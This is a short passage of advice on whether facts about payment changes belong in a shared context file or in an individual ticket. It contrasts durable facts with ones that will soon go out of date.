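The facts about finance's spreadsheet and the test server apply to almost any change to payments, so the engineer could move them to the context file to avoid repeating them. The fact about phone orders should stay in the ticket, because it will be out of date as soon as someone merges the two payment files.
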